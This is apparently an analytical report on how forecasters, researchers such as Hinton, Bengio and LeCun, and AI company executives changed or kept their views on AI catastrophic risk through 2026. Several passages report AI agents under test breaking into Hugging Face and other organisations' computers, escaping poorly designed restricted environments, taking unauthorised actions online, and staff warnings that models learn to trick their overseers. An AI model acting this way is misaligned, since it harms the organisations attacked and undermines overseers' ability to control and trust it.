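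Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. That is only 5% of their disagreement, but people who think a risk is very small can't consistently expect to change their minds by much. Take a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will find these abilities. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 3.37%. If it doesn't, she will lower it to 0.41%. The average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present one:

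(20% × 3.37%) + (80% × 0.41%) = about 1%

If the average were higher, she would already expect to become more worried and should raise her estimate now. By the same reasoning, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 1%. An open-minded sceptic and a stubborn one would therefore look much the same over eight weeks without dramatic evidence.

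The two sides also tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics generally did not find theoretical arguments persuasive, but said a real demonstration would move them. Similarly, Engagious's conservative focus groups found a script about AI risk more convincing once it described a real break-in by an AI model.

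Each side also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people trust their peers' reasoning and would assume that important new information had appeared. Kelman's concept of identification could also explain this, since people may want to share their group's view. Either way, an advocate may do more to persuade a group of sceptics by convincing one respected member than by sending all of them the same essay.

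### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns about superintelligence. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and took questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares wrote up the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

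About 180 people attended, and 89 answered anonymous surveys both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

The second survey also asked how much people had heard or read about such arguments before that day:

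| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing at all.

The 20% in the bottom row is only two people, so it is weak evidence that the lecture made experts less worried. If people who change their answer are equally likely to move up or down, the chance that both move down is ½ × ½, or one in four. Even this overstates the evidence, because Kestin and Soares tested for a fall among the experts and for a rise in every other group. Two experts moving up would have been just as striking, so the relevant chance is that both move in the same direction, which is one in two.

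None of the ten experts moved up. That is also only weak evidence that experts differ from people who had heard a great deal. If experts moved up as often as that group, 22% of the time, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that none of the ten would move up. The evidence that experts differ from newcomers is much stronger. If experts moved up 60% of the time, that chance would be about one in 10,000. The decline in movement as familiarity rises is therefore better established than the reversal among experts.

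"Experts" here are people who considered themselves experts on the arguments, whether or not they built AI systems. Some of the ten may have been keen readers with no technical training, and an AI researcher who had never followed the debate could have ticked "a little".

Another problem is that the question about familiarity came after the lecture. People who found the lecture impressive might have decided that they had known little before it, while people who were unmoved might have felt that they had already heard it all. This would produce the same pattern even if people's earlier knowledge made no difference. Asking about familiarity in the first survey would have avoided the problem.

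The study had no control group. It also did not survey people again later, so nobody knows whether the newcomers were still more worried a month afterward. Attendees may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, although the anonymous survey made this less likely. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered that survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares had a stake in the result because he gave the lecture, sold a book on the subject and helped write the study, though readers can check the arithmetic.

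The audience was also far from typical. Before the lecture, 93% of attendees already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title may be more inclined to worry than a minister whose adviser has scheduled a briefing for her.

If the fall among the experts was real, Kestin's counterarguments may have caused it, rather than the case for concern backfiring. One was that AI models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. Kestin and Soares suggest that people who knew the subject well may have been better able to appreciate these points. A comparison with an audience that heard only the talk could show whether the counterarguments caused the fall.

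### Why informed people moved so little

The simplest explanation is that people who know the arguments have already taken them into account. Someone who read about instrumental convergence five years ago has no reason to become more worried each time a speaker explains it. This fits the Harvard lecture, where a large share of the people already familiar with the arguments gave the same answer twice.

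But if the familiar people had once reacted as the newcomers did that evening, they should have arrived with higher estimates of the risk than the newcomers. Instead, familiarity had no significant relationship with estimates before the lecture, and the less familiar people gave higher estimates afterwards. The newcomers who chose to attend may already have been unusually worried. Familiar people may also have heard good replies to the arguments over the years, or their first alarm may have faded. If it faded, the newcomers' alarm probably will too, and a second survey a few months later could have tested this.

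Prior knowledge explains less about the forecasters, because the Institute gave the sceptics extra reading and question sessions with specialists, and as a group they barely changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think many of the disagreements came from different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached their continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast.

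This explanation fits the evidence best, particularly the finding that forecasters agreed about powerful AI by 2100 but still gave estimates of catastrophe more than 150 times apart. But it explains little if "worldview" is just a name for whatever disagreement remains. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, is more precise because it sorts each side's premises into definitions, facts, causes and morals. An advocate could use the same list to find where a particular official stops agreeing. For example, another chart of rising test scores won't persuade an official who doubts that AI systems will acquire goals of their own.

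People may also be defending a position. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody could soon prove them wrong. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-term forecasts, but not short-term ones, and expected other people's long-term estimates to be higher than they were.

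Both patterns have more innocent explanations. Someone who thinks the danger will begin only when AI far exceeds human ability would make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. People who mostly talk to others who share their worries are likely to overestimate how common those worries are. The patterns also concern only one side, so they don't explain why the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts either.

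Intellectual opponents seldom give up their theories, even when they run experiments together and have new data to argue about. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such projects reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Many better understood when each side's theory holds. By that standard, the forecasters' failure to converge is not unusual and need not reflect any special defensiveness about AI.

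The cruxes test defensiveness more fairly than the debates did, because participants wrote down in advance how particular findings should affect their estimates. Suppose METR finds an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and a sceptic who had said this would move her from 1% to 3.37% stays at 1%. Unless she can point to other news that offsets the finding, she is probably protecting her old view. The same would be true of a concerned participant who had said he would worry less if 2030 arrived without such a finding, but was no less worried when it did.

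## How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and LeCun did not

The sceptical forecasters spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments about AI risk and barely changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed theirs within months, although they had more to lose. They and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. For all three, accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe meant accepting that their life's work might contribute to it. Hinton and Bengio now warn the public about this, while LeCun says he isn't worried at all. By their own accounts, Hinton and Bengio were moved more by new AI systems than by any message. LeCun disagrees with them largely because of what he thinks those systems still can't do.

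### Hinton and the joke

Hinton had some worries about AI before 2023, such as autonomous weapons and fake news, but he told The Spectator Australia that he had more or less ignored the threat to human existence. According to TIME (2023), he had always believed that the brain was better than the machines he was building, and that making them more like the brain would improve them.

Hinton was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained to him why a joke was funny. In February 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and only needed to be larger. Part of his reasoning, which Bengio later summarised from a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge, is that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can. Human speech carries about 39 bits a second. If an AI system stores what it has learned in 70 billion 16-bit numbers, or 1.12 trillion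 bits, a network connection of 100 billion bits a second could copy all of it to another machine in about 11 seconds, while speech would take about 900 years. The comparison somewhat understates how well speech works, since one sentence can convey an idea without copying the speaker's brain. It also supports only the claim that machines could learn faster than people, and doesn't show that they would do harm.

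Hinton left Google in May 2023, partly because of his age and partly, as Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management, because he had changed his mind. It is hard to tell from interviews how quickly this happened. He said in one quoted by Fortune (2023) that he had "suddenly switched" his views, but TIME describes a "slow eureka moment" that lasted through February.

### The argument Bengio already knew

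Bengio gives the fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that people might lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, but he still thought AI research was good for society on balance. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

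When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had been trying to add to deep learning for almost a decade. The improvement probably came mainly from more computing power and data, and Bengio had been working for two years on a method that might close the remaining gap in reasoning. He now expected, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and he signed a public letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

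A shorter timeline alone can explain much of this change. Suppose Bengio had previously seen a 10% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. The risk over those 20 years would have been 1%. His new forecast implies at least a 90% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, which raises the risk to at least 9% even if he thinks such AI is no more dangerous than before.

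The same argument therefore had little effect on Bengio's work in 2019 and a large effect four years later. A survey six months after he read the draft of Russell's book would have found greater awareness of the risk but no change in what he did. Researchers who study persistence usually ask how much of an effect fades, but an argument can also have its main effect later, when events make it relevant. This gives advocates some reason to explain the argument to experts who don't yet expect advanced AI, but we don't know how often that works because nobody has counted the researchers who read the book and never changed course.

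Bengio thinks he was slow to change his mind partly for psychological reasons. He writes that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they dismiss the thought that it could be destructive or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He says he was "somehow looking the other way". In an interview with TIME, he compared the experience to learning that you had been building a bomb when you thought you were doing good.

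But Bengio reached this judgment about himself after he had changed his mind. Someone who honestly expects human-level AI in a century has little reason to drop his research, and needs no defence mechanism to carry on. Bengio also wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry. Wishful thinking would have pushed him towards LeCun's view, so it can't explain why he moved the other way.

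### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun argues that language models lack an understanding of the physical world, and that making them larger won't supply it. The Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out his comparison between a model and a small child:

| Learner | What it takes in | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 20 trillion pieces of text at about 3 bytes each | 60 terabytes |
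| Four-year-old child | 16,000 waking hours of sight at about 2 megabytes a second | About 115 terabytes |

By this count, a child of four has seen more data than a leading model has read. The totals don't measure how much either has learned, because much of what a child sees repeats from one moment to the next. LeCun's point about driving avoids this problem. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports his November 2026 argument that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies with billions of hours of recordings still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. He was replying to Musk, who had declared that superintelligence was here after a mathematician at Anthropic said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, with help from the company's AI model, though the proof was still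 unverified.

One reader replied that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is fair, though LeCun could answer that the machine should then be able to get the same training. A more serious problem for him is that an AI system doesn't need to drive to attack a power grid or help someone design a virus. His examples are good evidence that current systems fall short of general human ability, but weaker evidence that they can't contribute to a catastrophe.

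LeCun gave other reasons at an event in Seoul in October 2026, reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (박, 2026). He said that AI improves gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly acquire superhuman powers and rule humanity. He also said that developers can adjust language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. If progress is gradual, engineers will have time to learn from small failures. The sceptical forecasters reasoned similarly.

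The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 looks like a failure of that kind. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked, and that they got out because the restricted environments around them were "leaky and horribly designed". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, also held OpenAI's management responsible. LeCun's explanation of the escape is reasonable, but it is compatible with Gates's first argument, that AI systems may carry out an instruction in ways the people who gave it never intended. Whether better containment would also hold a much more capable system remains in dispute.

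LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, and wants to build AI systems that predict what will happen next in the world, so that robots can do things nobody trained them to do. If he succeeds, his technical objection to language models will not apply to the systems that replace them, and his confidence will have to rest on gradual progress and good engineering.

### Three ways an issue can touch the self

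Ego-involvement made people easier to persuade in some experiments and harder in others. *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989), a meta-analysis of 38 studies, compared how far messages persuaded people with high and low involvement. It explained part of the conflict between the earlier results by separating three kinds of involvement.

| What is at stake for the hearer | Example from the studies | Difference in persuasion when involvement is high (standard deviations) |
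|---|---|---|
| Enduring values | The hearer's position on abortion | −0.48 |
| Outcomes the hearer wants | A new exam at the hearer's own university next year, instead of elsewhere or in ten years | +0.31 with strong arguments, −0.26 with weak ones |
| The impression made on others | The hearer expects to discuss the subject afterwards | −0.17 |

If attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a message moves people whose values are at stake about 12 points less than it moves others. Strong arguments reduce the difference to about 7 points. On this evidence, an advocate who tells a researcher that her life's work is dangerous should expect more resistance than one who explains how an accident could close her laboratory next year.

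The result for outcomes seems to fit Bengio. The experimenters made an issue matter by moving it from ten years away to next year. Bengio's new forecast similarly brought human-level AI closer, and Russell's old argument then counted for more with him. But *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, reports two experiments in which this pattern appeared only among people who knew little about the subject, and Bengio knew a great deal. Johnson and Eagly also found that the pattern came mainly from researchers with ties to Ohio State University, and that other researchers found almost no effect.

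The result for values has weaknesses too. Most of those studies sorted people by answers they had already given instead of assigning involvement at random. People who care about a subject often know more about it, and may resist a message because they can think of better objections. The participants were nearly all students, and the researchers measured their attitudes soon after the message.

### Does a threatened identity cause the resistance?

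Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants. According to a recent theory, people do this mainly to protect their self-concept, so those whose sense of self is most closely tied to a belief should resist contrary evidence most. Two recent papers offer little support for this.

In *Ambiguity Undermines Persuasive Effectiveness*, Keating and Fan (2024) gave 112 students a message about drinking, and 591 American adults a message about face masks or a ban on semiautomatic weapons. Among students who didn't already hold the belief the message promoted, those with more of their identity at stake argued against it more in their heads. The adults did not show this pattern, and people with more of their identity at stake did not change their beliefs less in either experiment. But only about 126 of the adults disagreed with the message beforehand. A simple correlation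 among so few people would have about a three in four chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Johnson and Eagly found for values, so the experiment could have missed a real effect.

Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, asked whether people accept an unwelcome message more readily from someone on their own side. In experiments with 651 and 855 American adults, a conservative, liberal or neutral source proposed a tax on meat. In the first experiment, only Republicans with a weak political identity responded better to a conservative. The views of those with a strong identity barely moved whoever proposed the tax, although the source's politics should have mattered most to people with a strong identity. In the second, the source's effect on views of the tax did not differ significantly with strength of identity. The first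 result suggests that a respected colleague may have least influence on the researchers most committed to their position.

The adults in Keating and Fan's study also argued back less, and trusted the source more, when the message presented experts as agreeing. Nobody can honestly say that experts agree about AI catastrophe while LeCun disagrees with his fellow prizewinners, Hinton and Bengio. An advocate may be able to say that experts agree on a narrower claim, such as that a particular test environment was insecure.

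### Different theories, different surprises

All three men built their careers on deep learning, so attachment to that work can't by itself explain why only LeCun dismisses the danger. Hinton left his employer, while LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now has his own company, but three people are too few to show how much such differences in circumstances matter.

Their technical beliefs offer a simpler explanation. Bengio thought the main ability missing from deep learning was deliberate reasoning, and GPT-4 made obvious progress on it. Hinton thought machines would have to become more like brains, then saw one that was not very brainlike explain a joke. LeCun thinks the missing ability is an understanding of the physical world, and language models have given him much less reason to change his mind about that. When he said in Seoul that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already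 know, he made an exception for mathematics and software, as someone paying attention to results would. People who start with different theories of what intelligence requires can respond rationally to the same systems and still end up far apart.

The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys also came to expect advanced AI sooner, but they did not clearly become more worried about extinction. Bengio had already absorbed an argument about control, which could be why expecting advanced AI sooner was enough to alarm him.

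Defensiveness could still have delayed Bengio's change of mind by months or years. But people on either side can attribute the other's views to psychology. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and that AI company staff who belong to the effective altruism movement suffer from "paranoia". Some staff at these companies have sought counselling because they fear that their work could cause serious harm. Their distress suggests that they are sincere, but it isn't evidence that they are right. Bengio is more even-handed, asking people with strong views on either side, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

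### Affirming something else first

Unlike the 1956 self-insight experiment, *When Beliefs Yield* tested a way to lower resistance without telling people they are defensive. In self-affirmation, people first reflect on a source of self-worth unrelated to the dispute. Participants who did this found evidence against their own views on capital punishment more persuasive than other participants did. They were also more critical of someone who argued for their own side on abortion, so affirmation seems to have made them judge arguments more fairly rather than accept them more easily.

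Self-affirmation for an AI researcher would have to concern something like her family or her teaching, because praise for her contributions to AI might remind her how much she stands to lose. Such praise could also sound like flattery if it came from a campaigner. No known experiment has tried self-affirmation on AI researchers who are considering the dangers of their own work.

### From 2023 to late 2026

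More than three years later, none of the three had reversed his position. In November 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported Hinton's recent warning that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and cited his estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Forlini describes Hinton and Bengio as still deeply concerned. At a later machine-learning conference, according to Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, Bengio placed catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away, close to his 2023 forecast for human-level AI. LeCun was already publicly dismissing the danger in 2023, and in October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents.

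Hinton and Bengio have held their new views far longer than any of the experimental effects are known to have lasted, but this isn't persistence in the same sense, because the participants in those experiments received one message, while Hinton and Bengio have seen more capable AI systems every few months since 2023. They are also now famous for their warnings, so they would lose part of a new public identity if they returned to their old views. LeCun would face a similar loss if he joined them.

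People can't reliably report what influenced them, as the participants in the moving-light experiment described by Sherif and Cantril showed. Hinton and Bengio explained their changes of mind afterward, and their stories are well known partly because they are unusual. Their accounts show that eminent researchers can come to doubt their life's work in public, but not how many others would or whether anyone's message changed the two men's minds.

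A written forecast would be better evidence than a recollection, and LeCun has come close to making one by naming things that current AI can't do. If a robot matches an eight-year-old at tasks nobody trained it for, his case about the limits of AI will be much weaker, but his belief that engineers can make such a machine safe would need a separate test.

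## Company executives under rewards and penalties, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before he became famous for his warnings about AI, the executives who run AI companies still have to respond to investors, competitors and regulators, so their conduct can be a poor guide to their beliefs. Several of them had accepted by 2023 that AI could cause a catastrophe. But OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce that they were slowing parts of their work until the second half of 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into the computers of real organisations. These accidents explain the change at least as well as any message does.

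### Making developers act and making them want to

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided the ways of influencing AI developers into two kinds. Extrinsic measures are constraints and incentives that outsiders impose, such as a law against certain designs. They rest on the assumption that developers would not choose safe designs by themselves, so they usually need inspectors and punishments. Intrinsic measures make developers want safe designs, for example through the norms of their profession or a message from someone they respect.

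A developer's reaction to an extrinsic measure can decide whether it works. Baum's example of success is the law requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs, which most obey although the authorities rarely enforce it. His example of a possible backfire is a ban on burning the American flag, which some people think would increase flag burning by making it a form of protest. By the same logic, engineers who resented a law on reporting AI accidents might record fewer of them. Baum drew on other fields because there was little research on AI developers, so his argument is a reason to watch for such reactions but not evidence of how common they are.

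Baum counts stigma as an intrinsic measure, but an executive may avoid stigma for the same reason she avoids a fine. If she would go back to her old conduct once the press lost interest, she has only complied, which in Kelman's sense means agreeing while somebody is watching. Reputation can therefore work as a reward or penalty without changing anyone's mind.

The companies took six public steps towards or away from caution, and more than one pressure could explain each of them:

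| Date | Step | Most visible pressure | Other possible pressures |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Heads of AI companies sign a statement on extinction | Argument | Reputation, influence over future laws |
| February 2026 | Anthropic removes a pledge to pause | Competition | Doubt that pausing alone would help |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Accident | Its own safety rules, scarce computing power |
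| September 2026 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for a slower pace | Accident, faster progress in AI | Employees' warnings, a coming share sale |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training again | Accident | Reputation, after its public promises |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Argument | Reputation with lawmakers and investors |

### The signatories of 2023 already believed

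Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. The statement did not ask their companies to test, delay or give up anything.

The 2023 statement probably did not change these executives' minds either. OpenAI had already promised, in *Planning for AGI and beyond* earlier that year, to "operate as if these risks are existential", and Amodei traces his own work on AI risks to 2016. The statement's main audience was politicians, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, referred to the warning from AI's pioneers within days. The executives' involvement is therefore better evidence about who could deliver the message than about whom it persuaded.

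A request that would have required the companies to give something up was less successful. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Elon Musk signed it, but many other technology leaders disagreed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology.

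This argument is reasonable, and it implies that someone who rejected a pause in 2023 could favour slowing down once models became more capable. It was also convenient for the head of a company trying to catch up with OpenAI. Amodei gave this account three years later, and hindsight could have made his reasoning seem tidier than it was.

Chief executives in other industries had less to gain from a reputation for caution about AI. Fortune (2023) reports that Yale's CEO Summit asked 119 of them in June 2023 whether AI had the potential to destroy humanity:

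| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, within five years | 8% | 10 |
| Yes, within ten years | 34% | 40 |
| No, and not worried | 58% | 69 |

The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. The 42% who said yes would have a margin of error of about nine points either way if a sample of this size were random, but the executives had accepted an invitation to a virtual event. The question asked only what AI could do, so an executive who saw a one in a thousand chance of extinction could truthfully answer yes and carry on with business as usual. Egan, who first reported the poll for CNN, described little consensus among the executives about AI's risks and opportunities.

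The poll took place about two weeks after the statement on extinction. One poll at that time cannot show whether the statement changed any of these executives' minds, or what they thought after the accidents of 2026.

### Why a worried executive may not slow down alone

In January 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But the next month Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

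Competition can produce this result even if the executive is sincere. Suppose two companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. If one company slows down alone, the chance falls only to 9%, and that company loses customers and staff. If a law slows both, the chance falls to 5% and neither company is left behind. An executive who accepts these invented figures could refuse to slow down alone and still honestly ask for the law.

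An executive who cared only about market share could make the same request to hold back a rival. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes the investor David Sacks, who said that the easiest way for the companies not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Making regulation a condition, he wrote, would look like blackmail. But agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the government to grant waivers. Altman replied that companies could begin without a waiver or new legislation. His view weakens the legal excuse for not taking steps that a company can take alone, such as admitting outside evaluators.

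Amodei (2026) thinks competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This appeal uses reward and punishment, because the rival gains or loses staff, so it could work on an executive who didn't care about safety.

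The AI blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to say its safety practices attracted him even if the salary did. Rivals may then copy a practice that matters less to recruits than they think. Amodei gives no figures or named cases, so his "almost without fail" rests on his own recollection.

### An accident, a letter and an essay

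In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. That month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions that its models had carried out during tests. In early August, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions on the internet.

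On 18 August, OpenAI announced its first pause. 刘 (2026) reports in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the company had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It had since resumed some of that training, but its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. New monitoring had to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and OpenAI estimated that it would use about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

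OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks. That level comes from the company's Preparedness Framework, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

The second reason suggests how a warning can keep influencing a company after the people who first heard it have left or stopped worrying. If the warning persuades the company to write a threshold into its rules, the rule can take effect years later. A survey of attitudes would miss this. But a company can rewrite its own rules when they become expensive, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows.

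Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that two things had convinced him companies must improve their models more slowly: AI had begun to speed up its own development around that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

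He did not give the employees' letter as one of his two reasons, but he clearly knew about it, because his essay uses its central phrase and links to its website. He may have reached his conclusion because of the accident and taken only the wording from the letter, or the letter may have influenced him more than he says. The letter and the attack both date from July, so their timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

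He already believed in the danger before either. In June he had written *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for governments to have authority to intervene when companies deploy dangerous systems, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Over the summer he came to support a slower pace, a change he attributes to events.

Other executives replied within days. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI, like Anthropic, would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the plan. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", though Outlook India reports that he later thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide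 slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's delay of a model over safety and security concerns.

The day before the essay appeared, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, so the essay did not give him the idea of slowing down. The essay more likely prompted his promise about evaluators, because he made it the day the essay appeared and called the proposal "a great idea". Amodei may have persuaded him to adopt a particular measure without changing his view of the risk.

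This case has no control group. Every AI executive could read about the same accidents, the same employees' warnings and the same essay, often within a few weeks. Nobody can observe how Altman would have responded to the essay if his company's agents had never attacked anyone. The accidents could therefore explain any change credited to a message, and the executives themselves mostly credit the accidents.

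### Who gains from a slower race

The objection that executives wanted to protect their business applies most easily to Amodei. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had accused AI laboratories of stressing security problems to sell security products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the large companies' request to bend competition rules "a cartel by any other name".

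Gomez's reply is the kind of reaction Baum warned about. Companies will resent even a sensible rule if they think their competitors wrote it for their own benefit. Amodei's later proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the complaint. The critics have interests too, since Huang sells chips to companies that are racing and Gomez competes with those companies.

OpenAI had obvious financial reasons not to slow down. 刘 reports that the company's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and investors were disappointed. On the other hand, some online commenters suspected that "paused for safety" might become a respectable way to explain a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI was also short of computing power, and by September it had stopped accepting new subscribers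 to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so it could have used any computers that a pause freed.

Anthropic's later delay is somewhat better evidence of sincerity. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half of its lead.

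The delay did not threaten Anthropic's share sale, which was already over. The company had listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and will recover some of the lost time. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. But he had already named OpenAI's accident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so the delay cannot show what he would have done without it.

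### Employees and the people they work for

Employees can pressure executives because companies compete for staff. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a public warning. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits him with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream and so preparing a friendly reception for Amodei's essay. Siddiqui links OpenAI's new caution to former researchers' resignations and warnings, as well as to the accidents. A resignation letter gives an executive both an argument and a penalty, because she also has to replace the person who wrote it.

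The employees who speak in public seem more alarmed than the executives. In December, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) described continuing warnings from industry staff that the newest models were becoming too powerful to control and learning to trick the people who oversee them. Amodei believes companies can build AI safely and calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable".

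This comparison has a serious selection problem. Employees who feel calm about their work have no reason to resign over it or sign a letter, while a chief executive has to speak publicly whether he is worried or not. No known survey has asked the executives and staff of one company the same questions. An anonymous survey would be especially useful, because employees who criticise the company risk their jobs and shares, and executives who sound too frightened risk lowering the share price.

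Employees' work assignments are no substitute for such a survey. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said a quarter of the company's production engineering projects had stopped while engineers worked on security. These are large changes, but an engineer can accept a transfer because her manager asked her to. The decisions show the priorities of the people who made them, and the engineers may have been more or less worried than their managers.

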